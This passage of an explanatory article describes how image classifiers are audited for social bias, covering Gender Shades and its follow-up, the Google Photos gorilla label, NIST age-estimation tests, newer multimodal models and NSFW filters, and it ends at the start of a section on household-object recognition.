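# Auditing Image Classifiers for Social Bias: Methods, Findings and the Choice of What to Compare

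## What is a bias audit of an image classifier, and what does it compare?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns one or more labels to a picture, usually with a score for each. Phone apps use classifiers to sort photo collections, websites use them to filter out nudity, and hospitals use them to flag possible disease in scans. A bias audit tests whether a classifier's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. The auditor gathers pictures of people from two or more groups, runs the classifier on them and compares the results.

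Most audits rely on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a performance measure separately for each group instead of once for everyone. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an example of why a single figure is not enough. If 90 of 100 test cases come from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A right and every B wrong scores 90 percent overall and zero for group B. They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination, with agreed roles, that covers procedures and paperwork as well as outputs. Researchers who study image classifiers mostly use the word for the test alone.

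### From picture to label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in total. In an example from Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, a classifier turns those numbers into 10 scores, one for each possible label. It calculates the scores using another set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the scores fit a large collection of pictures with known labels.

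Classifiers differ in how they turn scores into labels. A single-label classifier returns the label with the highest score, so a picture is either "cat" or "dog". A multi-label classifier treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. In an example from a Western Washington University lecture, one picture shows a dog that is furry and sitting down, so the answer is yes for all three labels. Someone has to set a threshold for this type of classifier, the score above which a label counts as present. Rekognition, a tagging service sold by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, returns only labels with a confidence of at least 55 percent by default, though customers can change that minimum. A lower threshold produces more labels and more wrong ones, so the threshold is part of what an audit tests.

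Both of these types have a fixed list of labels that the developer chose before training, whereas a zero-shot classifier has no such list. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. Training on pairs of pictures and captions brings the embeddings of true pairs close together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user writes the candidate labels in ordinary words, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse". The model measures how close the picture's embedding is to that of each text and converts the results into shares that add up to one. Some label therefore always gets the largest share, even if it fits badly, and adding a label lowers the shares of the others. CLIP is a vision-language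 model, meaning that it handles images and text together. Many newer vision-language models answer questions about a picture in full sentences, so an auditor has to extract the label from the answer.

Face matching is a different task from classification. A matching system compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A classifier that guesses the age or gender of a face needs only one photograph. The press often calls both "facial recognition", but they make different kinds of errors, and a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

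### Error rates for two groups

Suppose an auditor tests the label "doctor" on 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 pictures of women. In each set, 200 of the people are doctors. The numbers below are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who receive the label | 180 | 120 |
| Doctors who do not | 20 | 80 |
| Other people who receive the label | 80 | 20 |
| Other people who do not | 720 | 780 |
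| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Precision | 69% | 86% |

Accuracy is the share of all pictures that the classifier gets right, here 900 out of 1,000 for each group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share that receive the label among pictures where it applies, which is 180 out of 200 for men and 120 out of 200 for women. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of each group's remaining 800 pictures that receive the label. Precision is the share of pictures labeled "doctor" that show a doctor. Prevalence is the share of a group's pictures in which the label applies, here 20 percent for both groups.

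So the classifier misses four female doctors in ten and one male doctor in ten, and accuracy shows no trace of it, even when the auditor reports it separately for each group. The 60 additional women it misses exactly offset the 60 additional men it wrongly promotes to doctor. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, write the relation as a formula, with α for prevalence:

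accuracy = α × TPR + (1 − α) × (1 − FPR)

When a label is rare, α is small and the true positive rate has little effect on accuracy. If a label applies to one picture in a hundred, a classifier that never assigns it is still 99 percent accurate on that label. Most labels in a large tagging system are rare.

The table also shows a gap in women's favor. A woman labeled "doctor" is more likely to be one than a man with the same label, so the classifier's precision is higher for women. But precision also depends on prevalence, which here is the share of pictures that show doctors. If only 5 percent of the pictures of men showed doctors, precision for men would fall from 69 to 32 percent, even with the same error rates. In most image collections, that share reflects how somebody assembled the pictures, so Hall and colleagues recommend that auditors either compare true and false positive rates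 or give every group the same mix of positive and negative examples.

Combining results across labels can hide a gap, just as combining results across people can. Hall and colleagues describe how a model might recognise objects equally well overall in pictures of men and pictures of women, but do poorly on neckties when no man is present and on handbags when no woman is.

### Two kinds of harm

How much an error matters depends on how the label is used. If a hospital's classifier misses a tumour, a patient goes without treatment, so the harmful error is a missed label. If a platform's filter mistakes a swimwear shop's photographs for nudity, the shop loses customers, so the harmful error is a false label. When such losses fall unfairly on a particular group, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls them allocational harms, a term from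 earlier work for harms in which people lose access to an opportunity or a resource.

Representational harm comes from how a system depicts or describes people, and it can occur even when nobody is denied a service. Katzman and colleagues think this is the more likely harm in image tagging, because people read tags, but tags are seldom used to decide who gets what. They describe four forms of it. A tagger can treat a social category as fixed and visible, for example by sorting every face into one of two genders. It can stereotype people, for example by tagging female doctors as nurses. It can also demean people, or erase them, for example by offering tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

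The standard example of a demeaning label comes from Google's Photos app, released in May 2015 with automatic labels for the people, places and things in a user's pictures. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend "gorillas", a word with a long history as a racist insult. The Google executive Yonatan Zunger replied, "This is 100% not OK," according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that he also promised, in the longer term, more care over which words the app applies to people and better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

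Google immediately stopped the app from labelling anything a gorilla. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that the block was still in place three years later, and The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) found it there five years after that. The Times reporters collected 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects and searched them in four companies' apps. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the collection contained all of them. Apple's app behaved in much the same way, and its only result for "gorilla" was a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape with the word on it. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had blocked the labels on purpose, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

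The underlying model may well have improved since then. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, the company's tool for searching the web by picture, it did not name the animal but returned photographs of other gorillas. This suggests that the system can recognize gorillas but withholds the word. The result does not show how often the system would confuse a person with a gorilla if the word were restored. The test also applies only to the search that Google Photos had in 2023. In September 2024, Google began to introduce a new one built on its Gemini models (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*).

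Error rates are a poor measure for a case like this. The false positive rate for "gorilla" on pictures of people was probably tiny in every group, and a tester with a few thousand photographs could easily have found no instance of the error. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface. Blocking the label sets its true and false positive rates to zero for everybody, so a tester who counted offensive labels would then find no disparity, regardless of how the underlying model behaved.

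Auditors have since developed ways to measure this kind of error. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022), a protocol from Meta's research arm, lists labels that are harmful when applied to a picture of a person, including "gorilla", "ape", "swine" and "prison". For each group, it reports the share of pictures for which at least one of the classifier's top five labels is on the list, at several levels of confidence.

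### Who audits, and with what access

A classifier can be audited by its developer or by outsiders such as academics, journalists and consultants. Public authorities either run tests themselves or require others to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, compared commercial face-matching systems across race, sex, age and country of birth in 2019, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Developers know their own systems and have the money to collect new pictures, but they often keep the results to themselves. Outsiders are more credible but have less knowledge of the system and less money. Barocas and colleagues say that most of the well-known evaluations are exploratory, meaning that they find gaps worth investigating but don't control for everything else that might have produced them.

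How much an auditor can find out also depends on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scale of access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as embeddings. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, and lets them retrain it. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Goyal and colleagues note that most studies of bias in computer vision have been black-box audits.

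That practice has a reasonable defence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. An auditor can query a classifier thousands of times, which nobody can do with a firm's hiring managers, and can reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's design. But Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor cannot examine an output filter, such as Google's blocked label, separately from the model behind it. The auditor also cannot determine what caused the original error. Two former Google employees who worked on the technology told The New York Times that the training collection had held too few photographs of Black people. That explanation is plausible, but AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist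 tropes* lists other possible causes, including racist tagging by the people who labelled the training pictures, and concludes that only an independent audit could settle the question.

### The four choices

Every audit requires choosing which groups to compare, which labels to test, which measure and reference to use, and which differences to count as bias.

An auditor can group people by a social category, such as race or gender, or by a visible trait, such as skin tone or hairstyle. Social categories matter more to people's lives, but they are hard to judge from a photograph, and an onlooker's guess (a perceived attribute) may contradict what the person would report. Grouping by a single attribute can also hide worse results for people with a particular combination of attributes. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, found this for darker-skinned women.

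The label set limits which errors a classifier can make. A classifier cannot label a picture "gorilla" once that word is removed from the set. With a zero-shot classifier, the auditor writes the label set, and OpenAI's own experiments with CLIP showed that changing it can change the findings.

The error rates in the table are one of several types of measure. Katzman and colleagues describe five approaches: looking for labels that are offensive in themselves or when applied to certain pictures, comparing how often each group receives each label, comparing performance across groups, altering a picture to see whether its labels change, and inspecting the model's internals. They argue that any of the five can be used to study any of the four representational harms, and that none is definitive. The auditor also needs a reference group, often the one with the best results, and a reference for what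 counts as a correct label. Barocas and colleagues warn that if the reference labels are wrong in ways nobody can trace, the results are meaningless, however careful the rest of the design.

The auditor must then judge which differences are bias. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither a gap between groups nor equal figures is enough to settle whether a classifier is fair. Suppose members of one group reach hospital at an earlier stage of a disease, so their scans show fainter traces of it. Even the best possible classifier will then tend to miss more of their cases. If the images do not represent the people on whom the classifier will be used, the comparison may also show a false gap or hide a real one, unless the auditor can explain how the images were selected.

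## Do face classifiers make more mistakes on some people than on others?

Most audits of face classifiers have found that they make more mistakes on some people than on others, though the gap varies widely between products and has shrunk in some. The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial classifiers in April and May 2017 that guess a person's gender from a face. All three were wrong most often about darker-skinned women. The worst misclassified more than a third of these women, while none of the three misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Two of the three companies have since stopped offering gender labels. Later auditors have reused the study's photographs or its design.

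### The Gender Shades test

The gap would have been hard to detect with the test collections of the time. In IJB-A, a set of faces that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the people. A classifier could have mislabelled all of them and still scored 95 percent overall. In Adience, a test set for gender and age classifiers, 86 percent of the people had lighter skin.

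Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and typical skin tones in the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range. Official portraits are also easy to classify because the light is even and the sitter faces the camera, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

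They based each member's correct gender label on the name, the title and the appearance in the photograph. All three products offered only "male" and "female". A surgical dermatologist gave each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers preferred skin type to race because a racial category covers many skin tones and its boundaries vary between countries. They then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", since a rating made from a photograph can easily be one step off. Merging the types loses some detail, because medium-brown skin counts the same as very dark skin.

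The table gives the percentage of each group that each classifier got wrong in 2017. Face++ is a product of the Chinese company Megvii.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the sample but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors. Grouping people by gender or skin color alone would have shown a problem but understated it. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 percent for all women and 12.9 percent for all darker-skinned people, roughly half its rate for darker-skinned women. The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, so their error rates have a margin of five or six percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

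The results for Face++ show why it matters to consider skin type and gender together. Skin type made no difference to its results for men, but it mislabeled darker-skinned women almost six times as often as lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++, a Chinese product, because earlier research found that face-matching systems tend to do better on people from the region where their developers work. It did about as badly as IBM's product on darker-skinned women.

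All three products mistook women for men more often than the reverse. This may be partly because of where each company had set its threshold, which customers could not change. A different threshold would have shifted some of the errors from women to men, but it would not have made any face easier to classify. Only IBM's product returned a confidence score with its answer. Its scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people of both sexes and ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women.

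### Were the photographs to blame?

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, and about 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people in the sample sat in African parliaments. A classifier that made more mistakes on poor photographs would therefore have produced much the same results as one that made more mistakes on darker skin.

To separate the two explanations, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which had the most consistent pose and lighting in the set and a resolution comparable to the European ones. They showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else. Face++ got 36.0 percent of the darker-skinned women and 0.5 percent of the darker-skinned men wrong, and made no mistakes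 on lighter-skinned people. IBM's error rates were 33.1 percent for darker-skinned women, 5.7 percent for darker-skinned men, 1.6 percent for lighter-skinned men and zero for lighter-skinned women.

So the gap remains when all the photographs come from one parliament, which means differences between countries' photographs cannot be the main cause. But only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, and a classifier with a true error rate of around 10 percent could still get all 27 right. Default camera settings also tend to expose lighter skin better, so two people photographed in the same studio may not get equally good pictures.

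The audit established which people the products failed on, but not whether skin colour itself caused the errors. The authors suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training pictures. None of the companies had disclosed what those pictures were.

### What the error rate measures

Buolamwini and Gebru call their main measure "positive predictive value" (PPV), another name for precision, and define the error rate as one minus PPV. But arithmetic shows that their numbers are consistent with the share of each group that the classifier labelled correctly, not with precision.

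Take IBM's results for women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the sample and had a "PPV" of 65.3 percent. Lighter-skinned women made up 23.3 percent and had a "PPV" of 92.9 percent. Weighting the two figures by the size of the groups gives

(21.3 × 65.3 + 23.3 × 92.9) / 44.6 = 79.7

which is exactly the figure that the authors report for all women. Real precision would not average in this way, because it also counts the men whom the classifier took for women.

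The figures that the authors list under "true positive rate" do behave like precision. Microsoft's classifier labelled 89.3 percent of women correctly and 2.6 percent of men as women. Women were 44.6 percent of the sample and men 55.4 percent, so the share of "female" labels that were right is

(0.893 × 44.6) / (0.893 × 44.6 + 0.026 × 55.4) = 96.5 percent

and 96.5 is the "true positive rate" in the paper. The two names seem to have changed places. This does no damage to the main finding and if anything strengthens it, because precision would have varied with the mix of men and women in the sample.

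### Did naming the companies change their products?

Buolamwini and Gebru published the companies' names and error rates. A follow-up paper, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), tested the same three companies' classifiers, as they stood in August 2018, on the same portraits. It added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-analysis company. The magazine *Communications of the ACM* described the broader question as whether auditing can help reduce bias in practice.

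Within seven months of the original audit, all three named firms had released new versions with smaller gaps between groups. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Only Face++ and IBM had error rates high enough to fall by 30.4 points, so at least one of them went from misclassifying about one darker-skinned woman in three to misclassifying about one in 24.

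The two firms that nobody had named, Amazon and Kairos, did much worse. Amazon's classifier got 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women wrong, compared with 8.66 percent of the whole sample. For Kairos, the rates were 22.50 and 6.60 percent. Given the make-up of the sample, darker-skinned women must have accounted for roughly three quarters of each firm's errors. Both firms' results in 2018 were similar to those of the named firms in 2017.

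This is decent evidence that the audit made a difference. Within months, three companies improved most on the group that the audit had singled out, which is hard to explain by routine updates. But the comparison was not an experiment. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their large investments in AI and their market share, and such firms may have improved faster even without the audit. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so we don't know whether they improved too.

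The measured improvement may not fully carry over to other faces, because the portraits were available for download and a company could have tuned its classifier to them. A new set of pictures would have been a stricter test. The named firms also received bad publicity and a precise description of the fault at the same time, so we cannot tell from the re-audit whether the description alone would have led them to improve.

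Some companies later dropped the labels. Google removed "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision labels in February 2020, saying that a person's gender cannot be inferred from appearance. That objection would apply even to a classifier with equal error rates for every group. IBM said in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire several face-analysis features, including gender and age labels. Nobody can now rerun the 2017 test on the Microsoft and IBM products because they have been withdrawn.

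### A new set of photographs

Buolamwini and Gebru called for a test on varied, everyday photographs as a next step. Such pictures are easy to collect from the web, but the people in them have seldom agreed to their use. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes developers who decided not to test for bias because they found no pictures they could use responsibly.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas. *Towards fairer human image datasets* (Nature Asia, November 2025) describes it as a dataset based on consent, and Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* adds that the participants were paid volunteers.

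Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the set lets auditors compare groups and also examine the effects of the camera and of surroundings such as lighting and distance. An auditor who finds a gap between two groups can then check whether it persists under similar conditions. The South African check did this with a single parliament, but its smallest group had only 27 people.

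### General-purpose models as gender classifiers

The products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested did one narrow task, but today a user can also show a photograph to a general-purpose model and ask for the person's gender or age. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four such models, which accept text, images, sound and video. Three are small models that anyone can download (Gemma 3n, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal), and the fourth is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four date from 2025, and their makers' newer models may behave differently.

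The faces came from two versions of Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of people of various ages and skin tones. Elobaid gave each model a fixed list of answers to choose from and used 120 images for each group. The table shows the percentage of women and of men whose gender each model got right.

| | Women, version 1 | Men, version 1 | Women, version 2 | Men, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
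| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 3n | 99.2 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 94.2 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 96.2 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 93.3 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 42.5 |

Apart from Phi-4's results on the second version, where its accuracy fell to chance, the gaps are small and may be partly noise. Gemini's five-point gap on the first version comes from seven mistakes on women and one on men, and on the second version Gemini did slightly better on women.

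These figures do not show that the 2017 pattern has disappeared, however, because Elobaid reports gender accuracy for women and for men without splitting either group by skin tone. If all seven of Gemini's mistakes on women were on the darkest-skinned quarter of them, the error rate for that quarter would be 23 percent, about the same as Microsoft's in 2017. Nothing suggests that this happened, but results for only two groups cannot rule it out.

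The gaps were much larger when Elobaid asked for an age and counted an answer as correct if it was within five years of the true age. On the first version, Qwen was correct for 60.8 percent of people aged 18 to 29 and 8.3 percent of those over 70. Phi-4 was correct for 57.5 and 12.5 percent. Gemini's accuracy was more even, at 55.0 percent for the youngest group and 40.2 percent for the oldest. Much of the problem was that models often repeated the same answer. On the second version, Phi-4 answered "30" for 75 percent of people in their thirties and 61 percent of people in their forties.

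A model that gives the same answer for most people will seem more accurate on the groups that answer fits. Elobaid also asked the models to name each person's skin type on the six-point scale, and counted answers that were one step off as correct. On the first version, Phi-4 mostly answered "type 3" and was never right for people of type 5. On the second version, it mostly answered "type 4" and was right for 96.2 percent of people of type 5. An auditor who had seen only one of these results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which people the model fails on.

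### Gender classifiers on artificial faces

Some developers still use dedicated gender classifiers, including free ones that anybody can build into a program. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three of these, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on 26,400 artificial faces. They made the pictures with an older and a newer version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, then cropped them to the face. Their requests, such as "front photo of a happy Black woman", varied the person's race, gender and one descriptive word, with 200 pictures for each combination.

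When the request contained no descriptive word, DeepFace recognised every man from the newer generator and 76.5 percent of the women. InsightFace recognised 89.8 percent of the men and 83.0 percent of the women. Both did worst on Black women, each recognising only 58.5 percent of them. FairFace recognised 99.8 percent of women overall and at least 95.5 percent of women of every race. This may be partly because its developers built it on a collection of faces balanced by race.

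The descriptive words changed the results for women far more than race did. On faces from the older generator, InsightFace was right about 84.8 percent of "happy" women and 28.5 percent of "unhappy" ones, while DeepFace's accuracy fell from 68.7 to 11.3 percent. InsightFace was right about 1 percent of "unhappy" Black women from the newer generator. Results for men varied much less, and DeepFace's accuracy on men never fell below 98.5 percent.

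These percentages may count some of the generator's mistakes as classifier errors. There is no real person behind an artificial face, so the "correct" gender is the word in the request. If the generator drew an unhappy woman who looked like a man, a classifier that labeled the face male would be marked wrong. However, FairFace agreed with the request on at least 88.7 percent of women's faces from the newer generator, whatever the descriptive word, so most of those faces must have contained usable signs of gender that the other two classifiers missed.

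Those two classifiers may have been relying on makeup to recognise women. Doh and colleagues observed that the newer generator drew "unhappy" women as older, less groomed and without makeup. A classifier that relies on makeup would fail on these faces. That would fit Buolamwini and Gebru's suggestion that the errors in their audit came from how people present their gender as well as from skin colour. But this is a guess until somebody tests it by changing only the makeup. The error rates on these generated faces can't be assumed to hold for photographs of real people.

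### Age estimation

The largest regular tests of face classifiers measure how well they estimate age. Laws in several countries now require websites and shops to keep minors away from certain products, and software that estimates age from a face is one way to comply. NIST tests such software on about 11 million photographs from US government files, and any developer may submit an algorithm. The files contain dates of birth, so the correct answers do not depend on an onlooker's judgement, unlike labels for skin type or perceived gender.

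Under a common rule called Challenge 25, the software lets through anyone it estimates to be 25 or older and asks everyone else for proof of age. If the legal limit is 18, a false positive is a minor the software estimates to be 25 or older. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which NIST keeps updating, reports these errors by sex and by region of birth. In the version of 28 August 2025, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher false positive rate for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys of the same age.

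That comparison is rough, because ages are not evenly spread within the two groups and a 17-year-old passes for 25 much more easily than a 14-year-old does. So Hanaoka and colleagues also give results for 17-year-olds alone. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds that each algorithm, of the five included, judged to be 25 or older in photographs from immigration offices.

| | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
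|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Yoti (third entry) | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| ROC (second entry) | 14 | 10 | 0.3 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Dermalog (second entry) | 11 | 29 | 31 | 7 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology (first entry) | 39 | 24 | 12 | 76 | 36 | 6 |

Regula's algorithm was among the most accurate in the test, but it let through 7 percent of East African girls and no East European boys. The margin of error on the 7 percent is about two points, too small to explain the gap. However, the ranking of groups by error rate changes from one product to the next. Dermalog's algorithm did worst on East European girls, and Neurotechnology's classified three in four East African boys as 25 or older. An auditor who tested only one company's software could not tell which groups age estimation software generally fails.

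The regions stand in for ethnicity, which the files do not record. East Africa, for instance, means Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, according to NIST's *daon_001*, a report card on one company's algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to estimate skin tone from the photographs because they consider this technically unreliable and expect the software to respond to many other facial features, such as the jaw and cheekbones.

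The harm also differs from that in a gender audit. A girl whom the software takes for 25 gets something she may want but loses the protection that the law intended for her. The opposite error makes adults prove their age when they should have passed, and it can affect men more often than women. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press report on the results of 15 May 2026, gives the rate of this error for a new Entrust algorithm as 6.0 percent for women and 12.8 percent for men. Software that slightly overestimates the age of female faces would let through more girls and hold back fewer women.

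On a set of visa photographs that NIST used in both 2014 and 2024, the best algorithm's average error in estimating age fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years. In both tests, errors were almost always larger for female faces. NIST says the reason is unknown. Makeup is an obvious possible cause, but NIST has not tested it.

The newest entries have reduced some of the gaps. In the update of 13 February 2026, an algorithm from ROC had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission for that group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. By May, Cognitec had reduced its average error for East African women, and Innovatrics had brought its error for East Africans of both sexes below 3.5 years. Average error is only a partial guide to who gets past an age check, because it counts a guess four years too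 low the same as one four years too high, and only guesses that are too high let minors through.

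## Do similar gaps appear in image filters, object recognition and medical imaging?

Audits have found gaps in all three fields, but the groups with the most errors are not always the same as in face classification. Filters for sexual content wrongly flag images of women far more often than images of men, and lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. Object recognition is least accurate on photos taken in poor homes. Chest X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes.

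### Filters for sexual content

Websites and builders of image collections use classifiers to remove pictures that are "not safe for work" (NSFW), which mostly means sexual. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tests three classifiers that AI researchers already use. NSFW-CNN is a conventional image network that scores each picture in five categories and flags it if the score for "porn" is above 0.7. CLIP-classifier feeds CLIP's embedding of the picture into a small network trained on about 242,000 images. CLIP-distance, which needs no training of its own, compares the picture's embedding with those of 17 sexual or offensive concepts and flags the picture if any of them is close enough. Its makers have not disclosed the concepts. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP-distance as a safety check and returns a black picture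 in place of any that is flagged.

The test pictures came from two public collections, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO. Annotators had already recorded the perceived gender and skin tone of the people pictured, and also their perceived age in GCC. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone belonged to the same group. They treated every picture as safe, so each flag counted as a false positive. The table gives the percentage of each group's GCC pictures that each classifier flagged.

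| | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Age 0–14 | Age 15–29 | Age 30–64 | Age 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The largest gap is between women and men. CLIP-classifier flagged nearly one in five pictures of women, though most of the flagged women were doing something ordinary, such as eating, playing sport or posing for the camera. Many of the few men it flagged looked feminine or did not conform to gender norms. It flagged only one of the 11,685 pictures without people. The gaps were smaller on MSCOCO, where CLIP-classifier flagged 5.1 percent of pictures of women and 0.8 percent of pictures of men, and CLIP-distance treated women and men almost equally.

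Such a filter changes the balance of men and women in the collection it cleans. The GCC pictures in the test showed men 1.75 times as often as women. Removing everything that CLIP-classifier flagged would raise that ratio to about 2.1, and a model trained on the remaining pictures would have even fewer examples of women.

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people in both collections. Gender Shades found the opposite pattern, with more errors on darker skin. Gender could explain part of the gap in flagging, because Leu and colleagues did not report skin tone separately for women and men. But gender alone seems unlikely to explain CLIP-classifier's gap, because women would have to make up about 43 percent of the lighter-skinned pictures and only 7 percent of the darker-skinned ones. The darker-skinned group had only 1,048 pictures, and NSFW-CNN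 flagged just one of them.

A low false positive rate is not always an advantage. A classifier that gives lower scores to all pictures of darker-skinned people will also miss more sexual pictures of them. Leu and colleagues could not check this because they had no reliable collection of labelled sexual images and had ethical objections to downloading and keeping such material.

CLIP-distance flagged 9.1 percent of pictures of children. Many of the children the three classifiers flagged were babies in nappies or without clothes, so bare skin may explain some of these errors, but Leu and colleagues could not say why the rate was so high.

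To find out what triggered the flags, they made saliency maps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. They used Grad-CAM, a method that works from the network's internal signals, for NSFW-CNN. They used RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records how the output changes, for the other two. The maps for CLIP-classifier centred on the face in almost every flagged picture. In one picture, a man showed much more skin than the woman beside him, yet the map highlighted her face. NSFW-CNN also reacted to hands and to people eating, and CLIP-distance reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

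These maps suggest that the classifiers have learned to associate women's faces with sexual content. That could happen if most of the sexual pictures in their training data showed young, lighter-skinned women, which would also fit the results for age and skin tone. This is a guess, since little is known about the training data. Saliency maps show where a classifier responds but not why, and the published ones are selected examples.

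The biggest weakness is the assumption that every picture was safe. Leu and colleagues note that GCC's loose collection method may have let in more pictures that resemble NSFW material, and that some flagged pictures had a more sexual tone. If more of those showed women, some of the measured gap comes from differences in the pictures themselves. But this seems very unlikely to explain a difference of 18.5 to 0.7 percent.

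### Household objects around the world

Object recognition can fail people who do not appear in the picture. The usual test uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items that records each home's country and monthly income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used it to test five commercial services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one research model. The version it used covered 117 kinds of object in 264 homes across 54 countries. Human judges counted a system as correct on a photograph if they thought any of its top five labels matched the recorded one.

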